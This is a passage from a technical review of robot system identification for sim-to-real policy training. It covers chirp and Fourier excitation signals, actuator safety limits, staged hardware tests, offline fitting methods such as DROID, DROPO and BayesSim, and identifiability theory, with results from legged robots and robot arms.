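The simplest test signal is a step, in which the planned angle jumps to a new value. It shows the delay before the joint responds, how fast it reaches the new angle and how much it overshoots. But the torque also jumps. With P = 60, a step of 0.3 rad requires 18 N·m immediately, so a limit of 5 N·m restricts the step to only 0.08 rad. Bjelonic and colleagues used random steps every half second on MINIMAL, a four-legged robot that weighs 4.2 kg, but avoided them on their larger robots to protect the transmissions.

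Friction can be measured with slow sweeps, in which the joint crosses the same range at constant speed in both directions. Friction torque reverses with the direction of motion, while gravity torque depends only on the angle. Half the difference between the two motor torques at the same angle is therefore the friction, and half their sum is the gravity torque. If sweeps at two speeds give a friction of 0.90 N·m at 0.5 rad/s and 1.00 N·m at 1.5 rad/s, the viscous coefficient is 0.1 N·m·s/rad and the Coulomb friction is 0.85 N·m. This method needs a measured torque, or at least a motor current and a reliable factor for converting it to torque.

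A chirp is a sine wave whose frequency rises during the test. If the frequency goes steadily from f₀ to f₁ in T seconds, the planned angle is

q̂(t) = A·sin( 2π·( f₀·t + (f₁ − f₀)·t²/(2T) ) )

The slow start of a chirp provides information about friction, and the fast end about inertia and delay. According to Bjelonic and colleagues, a chirp should ideally reach half the finished policy's command rate, or 25 Hz for a policy that sends 50 commands per second. Few robots can tolerate that frequency. As a minimum, the researchers recommend twice the highest frequency they expect in the robot's gait, which was about 1 Hz for their robots walking at 1 m/s.

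### How far a joint may swing

A swing of amplitude A at frequency f has a peak speed of 2πf·A and a peak acceleration of (2πf)²·A. At 5 Hz, a swing of only 0.1 rad amplitude peaks at 3.1 rad/s and 99 rad/s². If the inertia may be as high as 0.15 kg·m², that acceleration could take 15 N·m of torque.

Suppose the limits are 0.3 rad from the centre, 2 rad/s and 5 N·m. At 5 Hz, the speed limit allows an amplitude of 0.064 rad but the torque limit allows only 0.034 rad, so the torque limit sets the amplitude. At low enough frequencies, the speed or position limit sets it instead.

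| Frequency (Hz) | Amplitude allowed by position (rad) | By speed (rad) | By torque (rad) | Deciding limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 3.4 | Position |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.84 | Position |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.21 | Speed |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.064 | 0.034 | Torque |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.032 | 0.008 | Torque |

A chirp with a fixed amplitude would have to use the smallest amplitude allowed at any of its frequencies. Reducing the amplitude as the frequency rises is better. The amplitude can stay at 0.3 rad up to about 1.1 Hz, then fall in proportion to 1/f up to 2.7 Hz and in proportion to 1/f² above that.

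These torque figures leave out friction, which can matter as much as inertia. Bjelonic and colleagues fitted a damping of about 5 N·m·s/rad for the joints of ANYmal, a 53 kg four-legged robot. With that much damping, the joint in the table could swing only 0.023 rad at 5 Hz.

A swing can also be too small. With P = 60 and a Coulomb friction of 0.85 N·m, the joint does not start to move until the planned angle is 0.014 rad away, so the 0.008 rad allowed at 10 Hz would not move it. Play in the gears can also absorb motions of this size. In these cases, the chirp should stop at a lower frequency.

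### Fourier-series trajectories

Chirps work well for properties of individual joints, such as friction and delay. The masses and inertias of an arm's links are harder, because their effects depend on the posture of the whole arm. For these, engineers often give each joint its own sum of sine and cosine waves. For joint j, with L frequencies that are multiples of a slow fundamental frequency ω_f, this Fourier series is

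q̂_j(t) = c_j + Σ_{l=1}^{L} [ a_jl·sin(l·ω_f·t) + b_jl·cos(l·ω_f·t) ]

The coefficients a, b and c fix the entire motion, including its speed and acceleration, so an optimizer can search for the most informative one:

minimize over a, b, c:  tr(F⁻¹)

subject to, at every time t in one period:
q_min ≤ q̂_j(t) ≤ q_max
|dq̂_j/dt| ≤ v_max and |d²q̂_j/dt²| ≤ a_max
every monitored point of the robot stays inside the cleared workspace
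speed and acceleration are zero at t = 0

F is the Fisher information of the planned motion, and tr(F⁻¹) is the sum of the squared standard errors. The parameters have different units, so engineers should first divide each one by the error they can accept.

The last condition lets the robot start smoothly from rest. At t = 0 the speed is ω_f·Σ l·a_jl and the acceleration is −ω_f²·Σ l²·b_jl, so both sums must be zero. Because the motion repeats, the robot also ends each cycle at rest.

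Many papers instead minimize the condition number of the regressor, although it is a weak measure of precision. *A Convex Optimization-based Dynamic Model Identification Package* (2019) does so for the da Vinci surgical robot, with limits on joint position, joint speed and workspace. *Dynamic Parameter Identification of a Curtain Wall Installation Robotic Arm* (2025) plans Fourier motions for a construction robot and also keeps acceleration within a safe range. *Excitation Trajectory Optimization for Dynamic Parameter Identification Using Virtual Constraints* (2024) searches over 70 amplitudes, for seven joints and five frequencies, and reduces computing time by minimizing an upper bound on the condition number.

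The resulting motions are quite slow. *Dynamic Model Identification and Gravity Compensation for the dVRK-Si Patient Side Manipulator* uses a fundamental frequency of 0.18 Hz and six multiples of it, so one period lasts 5.6 seconds and the highest frequency is 1.08 Hz.

Averaging ten periods of a repeated motion reduces random noise by a factor of about three, and the scatter between periods shows how large the noise is. A steady change from the first period to the last suggests another cause, such as warming grease or a loosening screw.

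### From one motor to the whole robot

A mistake costs least on the smallest piece of hardware, so a sensible order is

1. a single actuator on a bench, with a known load;
2. one joint at a time on the robot, while the others hold still;
3. all joints together, with the robot suspended or bolted down;
4. light contact with the ground or an object.

In a bench test that illustrates the first stage, Bjelonic and colleagues clamped a hip motor from TYTAN, a 52 kg four-legged robot, to a frame with its shaft vertical so that gravity would not affect the motion. They attached a weight of about half a kilogram at three distances from the shaft and ran chirps from 0.1 to 10 Hz. The fitted inertia came within 2% of the calculated value for the motor alone, and within 15% for the added weight. They also found that the motor's built-in compensation for friction and uneven magnetic pull made its inertia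 appear 0.008 kg·m² higher, an increase of about 50%. The motor should therefore run with the same firmware settings during identification and later use.

In one of the 30 trials, with a high gain and a heavy load, the lever that held the weight broke. Scripted motions can damage hardware too, but this test was on a bench, so the robot's leg wasn't at risk.

Bench values do not carry over directly to the whole robot. For one hip joint on TYTAN, the fit gave an inertia of 0.106 kg·m², about four times the 0.025 that the researchers expected from the motor and its firmware. To find out why, they disconnected a thigh and let it swing like a pendulum, a test that needs no motor at all. The swing frequency f gives the inertia about the pivot, and subtracting the part due to the distance r of the centre of mass leaves the inertia about the centre of mass:

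I = m·g·r/(2πf)² − m·r²

With m = 3.775 kg, r = 0.30 m and f = 0.82 Hz, this is 0.418 − 0.340, or about 0.079 kg·m². The design drawings gave 0.023. Subtracting two similar numbers leaves an error of about 0.03 in the result, but the drawings' figure was evidently far too low. An engineer who set torque limits from that figure would have had no real margin.

In the second and third stages, engineers start with small motions and enlarge them after each fit. A first run at a quarter of the permitted amplitude mostly shows whether the signs, units and joint numbers are right. Suppose a run at the full 5 Hz swing of 0.034 rad then shows that the inertia in the example, previously assumed to be at most 0.15, is between 0.09 and 0.11. The torque limit now allows a swing of 0.046 rad, which lowers the standard error of the next estimate by about a quarter.

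The operator should stop if a joint moves outside the range that the simulations predicted, because the real parameters may lie outside the range that the limits assume. Higher torque than predicted can mean a cable has caught or a brake is dragging. Vibration that continues after the command ends suggests that the controller is close to unstable. The operator should also stop if there are knocking noises, the frame sways or motor temperatures rise fast. Another reason to stop is that the model fits the data less well as the amplitude grows, since the larger motion may be bending a part that the model treats as rigid.

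### Results on arms, a balloon robot and legged robots

*OmniReset*, the training method in Yin and colleagues' paper, teaches a robot arm to insert pegs, screw in table legs and fit drawers. Its software guide, UWLab's *Sim2Real*, explains how to identify the dynamics of the UR5e and UR7e arms. The arm follows a single 8-second chirp from 0.1 to 3 Hz while the computer records the joint angles 500 times per second. An evolutionary search called CMA-ES then estimates the joints' friction, the inertia of the motors and the delay, using 512 simulated arms in parallel for 200 rounds. Like SimOpt, the fit adjusts a Gaussian distribution of parameters, but it replays the recorded commands in the simulator instead of running a policy.

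On Yin and colleagues' UR7e, the fit reduced the typical difference between real and simulated joint angles from about 7 degrees to under 2. They trained the policies with friction and motor inertia within 20% of the fitted values, and did no further training on the real arm. The final policies, which used camera images, succeeded in 85% of real attempts with the peg, 56% with the table leg and 15% with the drawer, though the drawer policy had reached 84% in simulation. The researchers attribute such failures to small remaining control errors, which matter more when the arm has to flip a drawer. They did not test a policy on the arm without identification, so these rates don't show how much the chirp contributed.

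The tests on BALLU, a light two-legged robot that hangs from helium balloons, needed even less data. Cables connect its motors to its knees, so the knee angle is not simply proportional to the command. In *Residual Physics Learning and System Identification for Sim-to-real Transfer of Policies*, Sontakke, Chae and colleagues (2023) sent the motors 20 preset commands, spread evenly from 0 to 90 degrees, and recorded the resulting angles. They used a standard gradient-based search to fit eight parameters, including the stiffness of the knee springs and the motor gains.

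A policy trained with the improved actuator model moved the robot only 0.27 m forward, or 0.56 m when training also varied friction and the starting state. The data from the preset commands had not captured air resistance, which strongly affects a robot with balloons. Sontakke and colleagues then recorded command sequences from policies in simulation, replayed them on the robot without feedback, and trained a network to supply the missing forces. The next policy, trained with this network, walked 1.12 m. The replayed commands were fixed in advance but came from learned policies, which was acceptable because the robot cannot fall hard. The researchers note that hand-designed commands might have worked as well.

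Bjelonic and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for heavier robots. They suspended their four-legged robots so that the legs swung freely, and moved all joints at once with chirps. The left and right legs mirrored each other, as did the front and rear legs on some robots, so that their forces on the trunk cancelled. The chirps went up to 8 Hz on TYTAN but only 2 Hz on ANYmal, whose suspended structure could not withstand higher frequencies. About 20 seconds of joint-angle data per robot was enough, without torque sensors.

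The researchers fitted 49 parameters with CMA-ES: an inertia, two kinds of friction and an angle offset for each of 12 joints, plus one delay. The search simulated 4,096 robots in parallel and took 10 to 24 hours on one graphics card. They did not fit the controller's gains, because multiplying the gains, inertia and friction by the same factor leaves the motion unchanged. *AdaDexTrack* (2026), a method for dexterous manipulation, handles this ambiguity in the opposite way, by running sine waves of several frequencies and amplitudes on the real robot and fitting only the joints' stiffness and damping. Any error in the assumed masses therefore ends up in those two values.

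On ANYmal, Bjelonic and colleagues compared three policies with identical rewards. The first, trained on the design data alone, failed within about three seconds of walking forward, and a crane caught the robot. The second used an existing neural network model of the motors, the original version of which had needed about four minutes of data with torque measurements. The third used the fitted parameters. The second and third policies both walked steadily at about 0.85 m/s when commanded to go 1 m/s. With the fitted parameters, ANYmal later covered 4.1 km on one battery charge and TYTAN 6.1 km.

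No policy had run on these robots to collect the identification data. The comparison's baseline is weak, because the failed policy had trained without randomizing the robot's dynamics, which many engineers would have done. The comparison also does not include a policy from a loop like SimOpt's. The results show that scripted data can be enough for walking, but not that it is better than data from a policy.

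### What free motion leaves out

A recording made with the trunk held still contains no information about the trunk's mass. Bjelonic and colleagues calculate that when ANYmal stands, the trunk makes the joints' effective inertia 10 to 100 times larger than in the air. They consider this a reason to test in the air, where the trunk does not mask the motors. Their policies still walked because the trunk's design data were apparently good enough and because training varied the ground friction and included random pushes.

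Sobanbabu and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that scripted motions and tests of separate components suit subsystems but miss how the body, motors and ground interact in natural walking. The two positions are compatible because the tasks differ. ANYmal had to walk at a commanded speed. Sobanbabu and colleagues wanted precise jumps from a Unitree Go2 carrying 4.7 kg, about a third of its own weight, and moving its legs in the air would not have revealed that load.

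Engineers can measure some of the missing values without moving the robot. A scale gives the mass of a payload, and hanging it from two points in turn gives its centre of mass. If an object on a tilted board begins to slide at 20 degrees, the coefficient of static friction between them is tan 20°, or 0.36. For a legged robot, engineers can lower the hoist until the feet touch a force plate, then use the manufacturer's standing controller for slow squats. These contact tests come last because a contact force can rise much faster than a joint speed.

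Contact remains difficult even after good tests in free space. Yin and colleagues' simulated arm learned to turn a peg by pushing it against the back of the hole, but this often failed on the real arm because the contact forces differed slightly. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) builds on the same procedure with a UR5e working on a polished acrylic board. The slippery surface impaired policies that used the board to turn objects, and its reflections interfered with the wrist camera, so the researchers covered it with tape. *AdaDexTrack* cites its fitted values as the reason for varying the robot's own dynamics only slightly during training, but it varies the mass, friction and bounciness of objects widely.

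Impacts are the hardest test motions to script. A gentle test does not reproduce the forces of landing from a jump, and a realistic one loads the gears as much as a real landing does. Recordings of the robot running under a controller that already works, or being operated by a person, may contain such impacts.

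## Fitting the simulator to demonstrations and existing logs

Besides scripted motions, offline fitting can use recordings of the robot while a person guides it by hand or operates it remotely, and logs from a controller that already works.

### Who or what moves the robot

In hand guidance, also called kinesthetic teaching, the motors carry the arm's weight while a person pushes it through a motion. The person feels any contact at once and can stop. But the arm has to be easy to move, and the person stands within its reach, so torque and speed limits have to be low. The method also doesn't work for a walking humanoid.

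Hand guidance also hides the arm's own dynamics. Accelerating a joint with an inertia of 0.10 kg·m² at 5 rad/s² takes 0.5 N·m. If the person supplies that torque, the log records almost no motor torque, and a fit to it would return an inertia near zero. This problem doesn't affect objects, because a box on a table moves the same way whether a motor or a hand drives the gripper that pushes it. Hand guidance is therefore suitable for identifying the mass and friction of objects, while the arm's own parameters can come from scripted motions.

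In teleoperation, the motors alone drive the robot and the computer logs every command, so the data can cover both the robot and the objects it touches. The robot still needs its safety filter. The operator also reacts to the robot's motion, which can create the feedback problem in Wu's example. It helps to vary the demonstrations deliberately, for example by pushing the same object at several speeds and from several sides.

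The third source is a controller that engineers already trust, such as the manufacturer's walking controller or a policy that has long worked on another task. DROPO, by Tiboni and colleagues, does not require data from the new policy's task, as long as the recorded motion reveals the parameters that matter for that task. Using existing logs takes no extra robot time, but someone has to check that they contain the commands the motors received, and that nobody has since changed the payload, the gearbox or the firmware.

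### DROID: one demonstration of opening a door

*DROID* (Tsai, Xu and colleagues, 2021) fitted a simulator to a single hand-guided demonstration. A person led a Franka arm through opening a cabinet door. The arm then repeated the path ten times by itself while sensors recorded the torque in each joint. The repetition removes the person's force from the data, and every command is known because the computer sent it. In effect, the demonstration becomes a scripted motion that a person has already tried on the real door.

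The fit uses CMA-ES, the evolutionary search that Bjelonic and colleagues later used on their four-legged robots. Each round draws 30 parameter sets from a Gaussian and simulates the arm following the demonstrated path with each set. A set's score is the distance between simulated and recorded torques, plus a penalty if the gripper loses the door knob. The five sets with the lowest scores determine the next Gaussian.

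Tsai and colleagues trained three policies on the initial guess, three on the fitted distribution and three on its mean values alone. All nine opened the door every time in simulation. They then tested each policy ten times on the real door. The policies trained on the initial guess succeeded in 20% of trials, those trained on the fitted distribution in 80%, and those trained on the mean values in 86.7%. The last two results differ by only two trials out of 30, which is too few to conclude that training on the distribution was worse than training on its mean. The policies trained on the distribution opened the door slightly further on average, by 45 degrees compared with 42.

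Some of the fitted values clearly don't match the real physical ones. The researchers measured the knob's mass as 0.199 kg, but the fit raised it to 1.98 kg, and to 3.99 kg after they attached two springs to the door hinge without changing the knob. The extra mass probably compensates for an error elsewhere in the model. The fitted hinge stiffness rose from almost zero without springs to 1.06 with one spring, but only to 1.24 with two identical springs. A simulator with a two-kilogram knob was good enough to train a policy for this door, but that mass is not a reliable value for simulating another task.

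### Why a squared-error fit loses its spread

DROID keeps the Gaussian from the end of its search as the distribution for training. In Tsai and colleagues' own tests, most parameters still had some spread at that point. When Tiboni and colleagues used DROID with recorded positions and velocities in place of torques, the spread shrank to almost nothing in every test. They explain this with a short argument. Let J(ξ) be the squared error between simulation and recording for parameters ξ. For any distribution p,

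E_{ξ∼p} [ J(ξ) ] ≥ min over ξ of J(ξ)

The average error over p can't be smaller than the error of the best ξ, and the two are equal only if p puts all its probability on that ξ. A search that minimizes the average error therefore removes the spread in p, even if the data contain little information about ξ. Any spread that remains shows how early the search stopped, not how uncertain the parameters are.

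By the same argument, SimOpt is partly protected against this. It compares runs of a policy trained on the distribution. A policy trained on a single wrong ξ would usually behave differently on the robot, which would raise the error in the next round. Offline methods have no next round in which to detect the mistake. One remedy is to keep the single best value and add a margin by hand, as Yin and colleagues did for their UR7e arm. DROPO instead estimates the spread from the data.

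### DROPO, step by step

DROPO fits a mean and a standard deviation for each parameter, so φ has 2d numbers for d parameters. The method assumes that the parameters vary independently.

1. Align the recordings. Data from a motion capture system arrive later than data from the joint sensors, so engineers shift them to a common clock, draw a smooth curve through the measurements and read it off at the simulator's time steps.
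2. Choose a rough starting φ by replaying the recording in simulation.
3. Draw K sets of parameters, ξ₁ to ξ_K, from p_φ.
4. For each recorded state s_t and each ξ_k, set the simulator to exactly s_t, apply the recorded commands for the next λ time steps, and note the state it reaches.
5. Describe these K simulated states by a Gaussian with mean s̄_t and covariance Σ_t.
6. Calculate how probable the real state s_{t+λ} is under this Gaussian, and add up the logarithms over the whole recording.
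7. Let CMA-ES change φ so that the sum grows, and repeat from step 3 until φ settles.
8. Train one policy on the final distribution.

The formulas for steps 5 to 7 are

s̄_t = (1/K) Σ_k s^k_{t+λ}

Σ_t = Cov_k( s^k_{t+λ} ) + diag(ε)

log L_t = −½ [ log det Σ_t + (s_{t+λ} − s̄_t)ᵀ Σ_t⁻¹ (s_{t+λ} − s̄_t) ] + constant

maximize over φ:  Σ_t log L_t

where s^k_{t+λ} is the state that the simulator reaches with parameters ξ_k, and Cov_k is the covariance over the K simulations. The second term in the brackets is the squared prediction error divided by the predicted variance, so a miss costs less if the simulations disagreed widely. The first term makes wide predictions costly in general. The best φ spreads the simulated states about as far as the simulator typically misses the real one.

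The reset in step 4 keeps errors from building up over the recording, which is why DROPO's replays did not drift as DROID's did in the 2022 benchmark. The number λ sets the length of each short replay. A longer replay makes the effect of the parameters easier to distinguish from sensor noise. For example, if the friction coefficients of two sliding boxes differ by 0.05, their speeds differ by only 0.005 m/s after one 10-millisecond step, but by 0.05 m/s after ten steps.

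In step 8, the policy learns the task from its own reward in simulation, without using the demonstration. The simulation's parameters are drawn from within two standard deviations of the mean.

### Choosing ε

DROPO adds a variance ε, unrelated to the ε in SimOpt, to every prediction to account for sensor noise. For example, suppose a simulated puck has a single parameter, the speed v that it loses in each time step. DROPO fits the mean μ and standard deviation σ of v. Half of the recorded steps show a loss of 0.9 cm/s and the other half a loss of 1.1 cm/s.

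With μ = 1, the average squared error is σ² + 0.01, which is smallest at σ = 0. The likelihood is highest when σ² + ε = 0.01, because the predicted variance then matches the scatter in the real data. If ε is 0, σ is 0.1 cm/s. If ε is 0.0064, σ falls to 0.06 cm/s, and if ε is 0.01 or more, σ is 0 and DROPO returns a single value, as DROID does.

The recording alone can't distinguish an uneven surface from a noisy speed measurement. The policy should train with variation caused by the surface but not with measurement noise, and the choice of ε determines which of the two the fit assumes. Tiboni and colleagues recommend repeating the fit with increasing values of ε until the squared error between simulation and recording stops falling noticeably. In their tests with artificial noise, the error dropped sharply when ε reached the true noise variance. Each value requires another complete fit, which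 makes DROPO slow to tune. If the noise comes mainly from the sensors, a recording of the motionless robot gives a first estimate for ε.

Tiboni and colleagues call a large ε the conservative choice because at worst it yields an ordinary point estimate. That is conservative for the fit, but not necessarily safe for the robot. The braking controller in the earlier example became unstable because its training never included a joint lighter than the simulated one. If engineers are unsure about ε and the robot is expensive, they should widen the fitted distribution before training.

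### Hopper's masses

Tiboni and colleagues first tested DROPO on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with four links. They gave it 1,000 transitions, or eight seconds of motion, from a simulator whose masses they knew. DROPO recovered all four masses to the gram, and to within 4 grams when noise was added. DROID did equally well. In another test, the masses changed at random every 25 transitions, with a standard deviation of 0.25 kg. DROPO recovered both the means and the spread, whereas DROID returned almost no spread.

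The third test is closer to working with a real robot, where the simulator always has some error. The researchers made the simulator's torso 1 kg too light and did not allow the methods to correct it.

| Link | True mass (kg) | DROPO, mean and standard deviation (kg) | DROID, mean (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso | 3.534 | 2.534, fixed | 2.534, fixed |
| Thigh | 3.927 | 4.707 ± 0.667 | 4.021 |
| Lower leg | 2.714 | 3.181 ± 0.206 | 3.591 |
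| Foot | 5.089 | 4.385 ± 0.826 | 4.845 |

No single set of masses can reproduce the whole recording when the torso mass is wrong, so DROPO widened the other three distributions. It also shifted their means, making the thigh and lower leg heavier than their true values and the foot lighter. Policies trained on these distributions did almost as well in the true simulator as a policy trained there directly, while policies from DROID did much worse. A link's mass doesn't change from one step to the next, so a large fitted spread in a low-noise recording suggests that something else in the model is wrong.

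These tests provide little evidence about safe data collection, because the recordings came from partly trained policies that had learned directly in the target simulator. The equivalent would be running a partly trained policy on the real robot. The results show that DROPO can estimate the masses from a suitable recording, but they don't show that a demonstration or an old log of a legged robot would be suitable.

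### Pushing a box

For a test with real hand guidance, Tiboni and colleagues filled a box with steel bolts on one side and bubble wrap on the other, so that it turned when pushed off centre. A person guided a Franka Panda arm for about 13 seconds while it pushed the box, and a motion capture system tracked the box. The researchers fitted five parameters: the box's mass, its friction in two directions and two coordinates of its centre of mass. They then trained policies to push the box to a target position and ran them on the real arm.

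The policies trained with DROPO did consistently better than those from DROID, BayesSim or randomly chosen ranges, and in the best case the box ended 2 cm from the target. DROPO used 13 seconds of gentle motion in place of all the rounds of a loop like SimOpt's, and the first policy to run on the arm was already fully trained.

The fitted values are less convincing. DROPO estimated the centre of mass to be 3.2 cm from the middle of the box along one axis, at the limit of the search range. Along the other axis, DROPO's estimate was 1.2 cm from the middle and DROID's was 2.8 cm from it on the opposite side, although both used the same recording. Balancing the box on an edge would have located the centre of mass in a minute.

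DROPO's standard deviations were also tiny in this test, about 0.1 grams for the mass and at most 0.003 for friction, so there was hardly any randomization. DROPO's lead more likely came from the different mean values, although Tiboni and colleagues take the result as support for combining identification with randomization.

A second experiment on a real arm fits this reading. A Kuka arm with a hockey stick had to hit a puck so that it stopped at a chosen point on a whiteboard. DROPO and DROID did about equally well, and both clearly beat randomly chosen ranges. The arm makes one stroke and cannot correct it, so a policy gains little from training on a range of frictions. The five recordings lasted 37.5 seconds in total, but the puck moved for only about one second in each, and the rest contained no information about the puck.

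### Friction across the push

Tiboni and colleagues also tested DROPO on a simulated version of the box task, where they knew the box's true parameters. They recorded 50 short pushes and drew new parameters for each one. Friction had a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.20, both along and across the push. DROPO estimated a mean friction of 0.68 with a standard deviation of 0.18 along the push, and a mean of 0.60 with a standard deviation of only 0.03 across it.

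The sideways estimate is poor because the box hardly moved sideways. Changing the sideways friction barely affected the simulated motion, and changes in other parameters could offset that small effect. The narrow spread is more dangerous than the error, because the true average lies six standard deviations from the estimated one and training would draw the sideways friction only from between 0.54 and 0.67. The spread was this narrow even though the researchers had set ε to 0, which favours wide distributions.

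The policies trained on this distribution performed almost as well as those trained on the true one, probably because their target was ahead of the robot and to the left, so they still mostly had to push forward. A policy that has to slide the box sideways would depend on the incorrect value. The person guiding the arm can easily fix this by also pushing the box from the side.

### Working out the commands

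A simulator needs commands to replay, but an arm under hand guidance receives none that correspond to its motion. In principle, engineers can calculate them from the motion. For the tracking controller τ = P·(q̂ − q) − D·q̇, the planned angle that would have produced the measured motion is

q̂ = q + (τ + D·q̇)/P

The torque τ in this formula depends on the masses and friction being fitted. Tiboni and colleagues avoid this circularity by assuming a perfect controller, meaning that the arm went exactly where it was commanded to go.

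The assumption matters most when the arm pushes hard. With P = 60 N·m/rad, a joint that pushes with 3 N·m needs a planned angle 0.05 rad ahead of the measured one, which is 2.5 cm at a distance of half a metre. If engineers leave out this lead, the simulated arm pushes too weakly, and the fit may compensate by making the box lighter or more slippery. Stiffer controllers reduce the problem. Tiboni and colleagues found that DROPO coped with the discrepancy on their setup, but the discrepancy could have caused the odd centre of mass.

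Tsai and colleagues' procedure avoids the calculation because the arm repeats the demonstrated path on its own while the computer logs the commands. The repetition should start slowly, with nobody inside the fence, because a path that was safe when a person guided the arm by hand may be less safe at full speed.

### BayesSim and unfamiliar recordings

*BayesSim* (Ramos, Possas and Fox, 2019) also infers a distribution over the simulator's parameters, but without calculating a likelihood. The method runs the policy that collected the data in simulators with many different parameters, and trains a neural network to predict the parameters from the resulting motion. Engineers then feed the real recording into the network to get the distribution. In the paper's own tests, policies trained on the inferred distribution did better than policies trained on uniform ranges.

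Tiboni and colleagues could not simulate the person who guided the robot by hand, so they replayed the recorded commands. For the real box, one version of BayesSim placed the centre of mass more than 20 cm from the middle in both directions, well outside the box. Another version gave a more plausible position but sometimes predicted a negative mass. The researchers suspect that the network gave poor estimates because it was trained only on simulated motion, and no simulator in its training data could have produced the real recording. Their comparison used BayesSim outside its intended setting, so it is weak evidence against the method when the policy that collected the data is available. DROPO needs only the recorded states and commands, so it can also use old logs whose controller no longer exists.

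### When part of the state is missing

DROPO needs the position and velocity of every part of the robot, and of every object it touches, to reset the simulator. These can be measured for an arm bolted to a table, with sensors in its joints and cameras around it. A walking robot's log usually contains only an estimate of the trunk's velocity, and if that estimate is off by 0.05 m/s, every short replay starts at the wrong speed. The fit may then change a mass or friction coefficient to compensate.

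The reset is impossible with a soft robot, because its body can bend in infinitely many ways and sensors can track only a few points on it. *Domain Randomization for Robust, Affordable and Effective Closed-loop Control of Soft Robots* (Tiboni, Protopapa and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduces a version of DROPO without resets. It starts every replay from the known initial state and applies all the commands up to the step it is evaluating. Errors build up during the replay, as they do in DROID, so the fit first uses only the early steps and gradually extends to the whole recording. Fitting a five-second recording took about 48 hours on 20 processor cores.

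The researchers tested this version only in simulation, on a flexible trunk that bends when cables pull on it. In a reaching task, it recovered the material's Poisson's ratio (how much the material narrows when stretched), but it estimated the trunk's mass at 0.64 kg when the true value was 0.42 kg, and its stiffness at 6,878 units when the true value was 4,500. Both of these wrong estimates had standard deviations close to zero.

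Both errors are about 53%, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, because a trunk that is 1.5 times as heavy and 1.5 times as stiff sags by the same amount and swings at the same frequency. The commands set the length of the cables, so the recording included no force that could distinguish the two trunks. In a pushing task, the estimated mass and stiffness were both about 24% too high, and the estimated mass of the pushed cube was too high by a similar factor. When the researchers fixed the stiffness at 20% below its true value, the estimated mass of the trunk was 0.50 kg, rather than the 0.34 kg that would have preserved the ratio of mass to stiffness. In the tests where the stiffness was not fixed at this wrong value, policies trained on the fitted distributions performed about as well as those trained on the true values, since the robot's motion depended mostly on the ratio.

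### What more data can fix

In *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) choose the φ with the highest likelihood, as DROPO does, and analyze how this estimate, φ̂_N, behaves as the number of recorded transitions N grows. They prove that φ̂_N converges in probability to (ξ*, 0), where ξ* is the robot's true parameters and 0 is the spread around them. They also prove that it converges with probability one if the likelihood also changes smoothly enough with φ.

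The spread is zero because the theory assumes that the simulator matches the robot exactly for some ξ*, so enough data removes all uncertainty. If the simulator omits something, as in the Hopper test with the wrong torso, the estimate approaches whichever distribution gives the data the highest likelihood. The theorems don't guarantee that a policy trained on that distribution will work.

Other assumptions are easier to meet. The search range must be bounded, the simulator's predictions must change continuously with ξ, and no recorded transition may be practically impossible under any distribution in the search. The proofs assume independent transitions, but the first theorem only requires that the statistics of the recording stay the same over time. Data recorded with one fixed controller can meet this condition, but a year of logs that spans two firmware updates would not.

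The most important assumption is identifiability. Let q_φ(· | s, a) be the distribution of next states that the simulator predicts under p_φ for state s and command a, and let p_ξ* be the true one. Identifiability requires that

if q_φ(· | s, a) = p_ξ*(· | s, a) for almost all (s, a) in the data, then φ = (ξ*, 0)

The distribution can be identified only if no other distribution explains the recorded states and commands equally well. Whether this condition holds depends on the recorded motion, not on the number of recordings. A third theorem states that if the condition fails, the estimate only approaches the set of distributions that the data cannot distinguish. Where the estimate ends up in that set depends on the starting guess and the search algorithm.

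For example, to push a box of mass m and friction coefficient μ at acceleration a, the gripper must apply a force F = μ·m·g + m·a, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At constant speed a is zero, so the recording determines only the product μ·m. A 1 kg box with a friction coefficient of 0.40 and a 0.8 kg box with a coefficient of 0.50 both need 3.9 N. A thousand more pushes at constant speed would determine the product very precisely but leave the mass as uncertain as before. A single recording of the box sliding freely after a push gives μ, because the box slows down at the rate μ·g. Dividing the product by μ then gives the mass.

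The theorems don't give the number of transitions needed or the size of the set of indistinguishable distributions. Fickinger and colleagues say they can't bound that size without further assumptions. In the Hopper test, ten transitions were enough when there was almost no noise, and several hundred were enough when there was more, so the amount of data is unlikely to be the main difficulty if the motion is informative. Engineers can calculate an existing log's Fisher information before starting a fit that may take days, and record a new motion for any parameter the log does not determine.

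Neither DROID nor DROPO was tested on a real robot that can fall. For a legged robot, a reasonable plan is to first fit the joint parameters to chirps recorded with the robot suspended, as Bjelonic and colleagues did, and then hold them fixed. The trunk's mass and the ground friction can then be estimated from logs of the manufacturer's walking controller, provided that the robot sped up, slowed down and occasionally slipped in them.

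## Checking the estimate and the first run of a trained policy

Offline fitting may only postpone the danger. However safely engineers collect the data, the policy they train on the fitted simulator must eventually run on the robot, and it may fail, as the policy trained on ANYmal's design data did within seconds.

The first run of a policy trained after offline fitting still carries some risk. But a loop like SimOpt's runs a new policy on the robot in every round, and in the early rounds the simulator is too inaccurate to screen the policy reliably. With offline fitting, engineers can check the simulator first, then use it to check the policy, and they have only one policy to release and can spend as long as they like checking it.

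A project can still require several first runs. In *From Festival Video to the Stage*, Shehata (2026) taught a Unitree G1 a Japanese festival dance in eleven versions, changing one thing at a time and testing each version in simulation and then on the robot. Each new policy therefore differed in only one respect from the one tested before it.

### Predicting a different kind of motion

A fitted simulator usually reproduces the recording used to fit it, so a better test is to compare it with a held-out recording of a different kind of motion.

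Khorshidi, Dawood and colleagues (2024) show why in *Physically-Consistent Parameter Identification of Robots in Contact*. They fitted three models to 10,000 samples of a simulated 2.5 kg four-legged robot, Solo12, trotting at various speeds: a least-squares fit that permitted only physically possible masses and inertias, a least-squares fit without that constraint, and a neural network. They then used each model to predict the joint torques in new recordings.

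| Test motion | Constrained fit, error (N·m) | Unconstrained fit, error (N·m) | Neural network, error (N·m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trot like the training data | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| Trot at new speeds | 0.65 | 1.72 | 1.07 |
| Jump | 0.71 | 3.41 | 2.40 |

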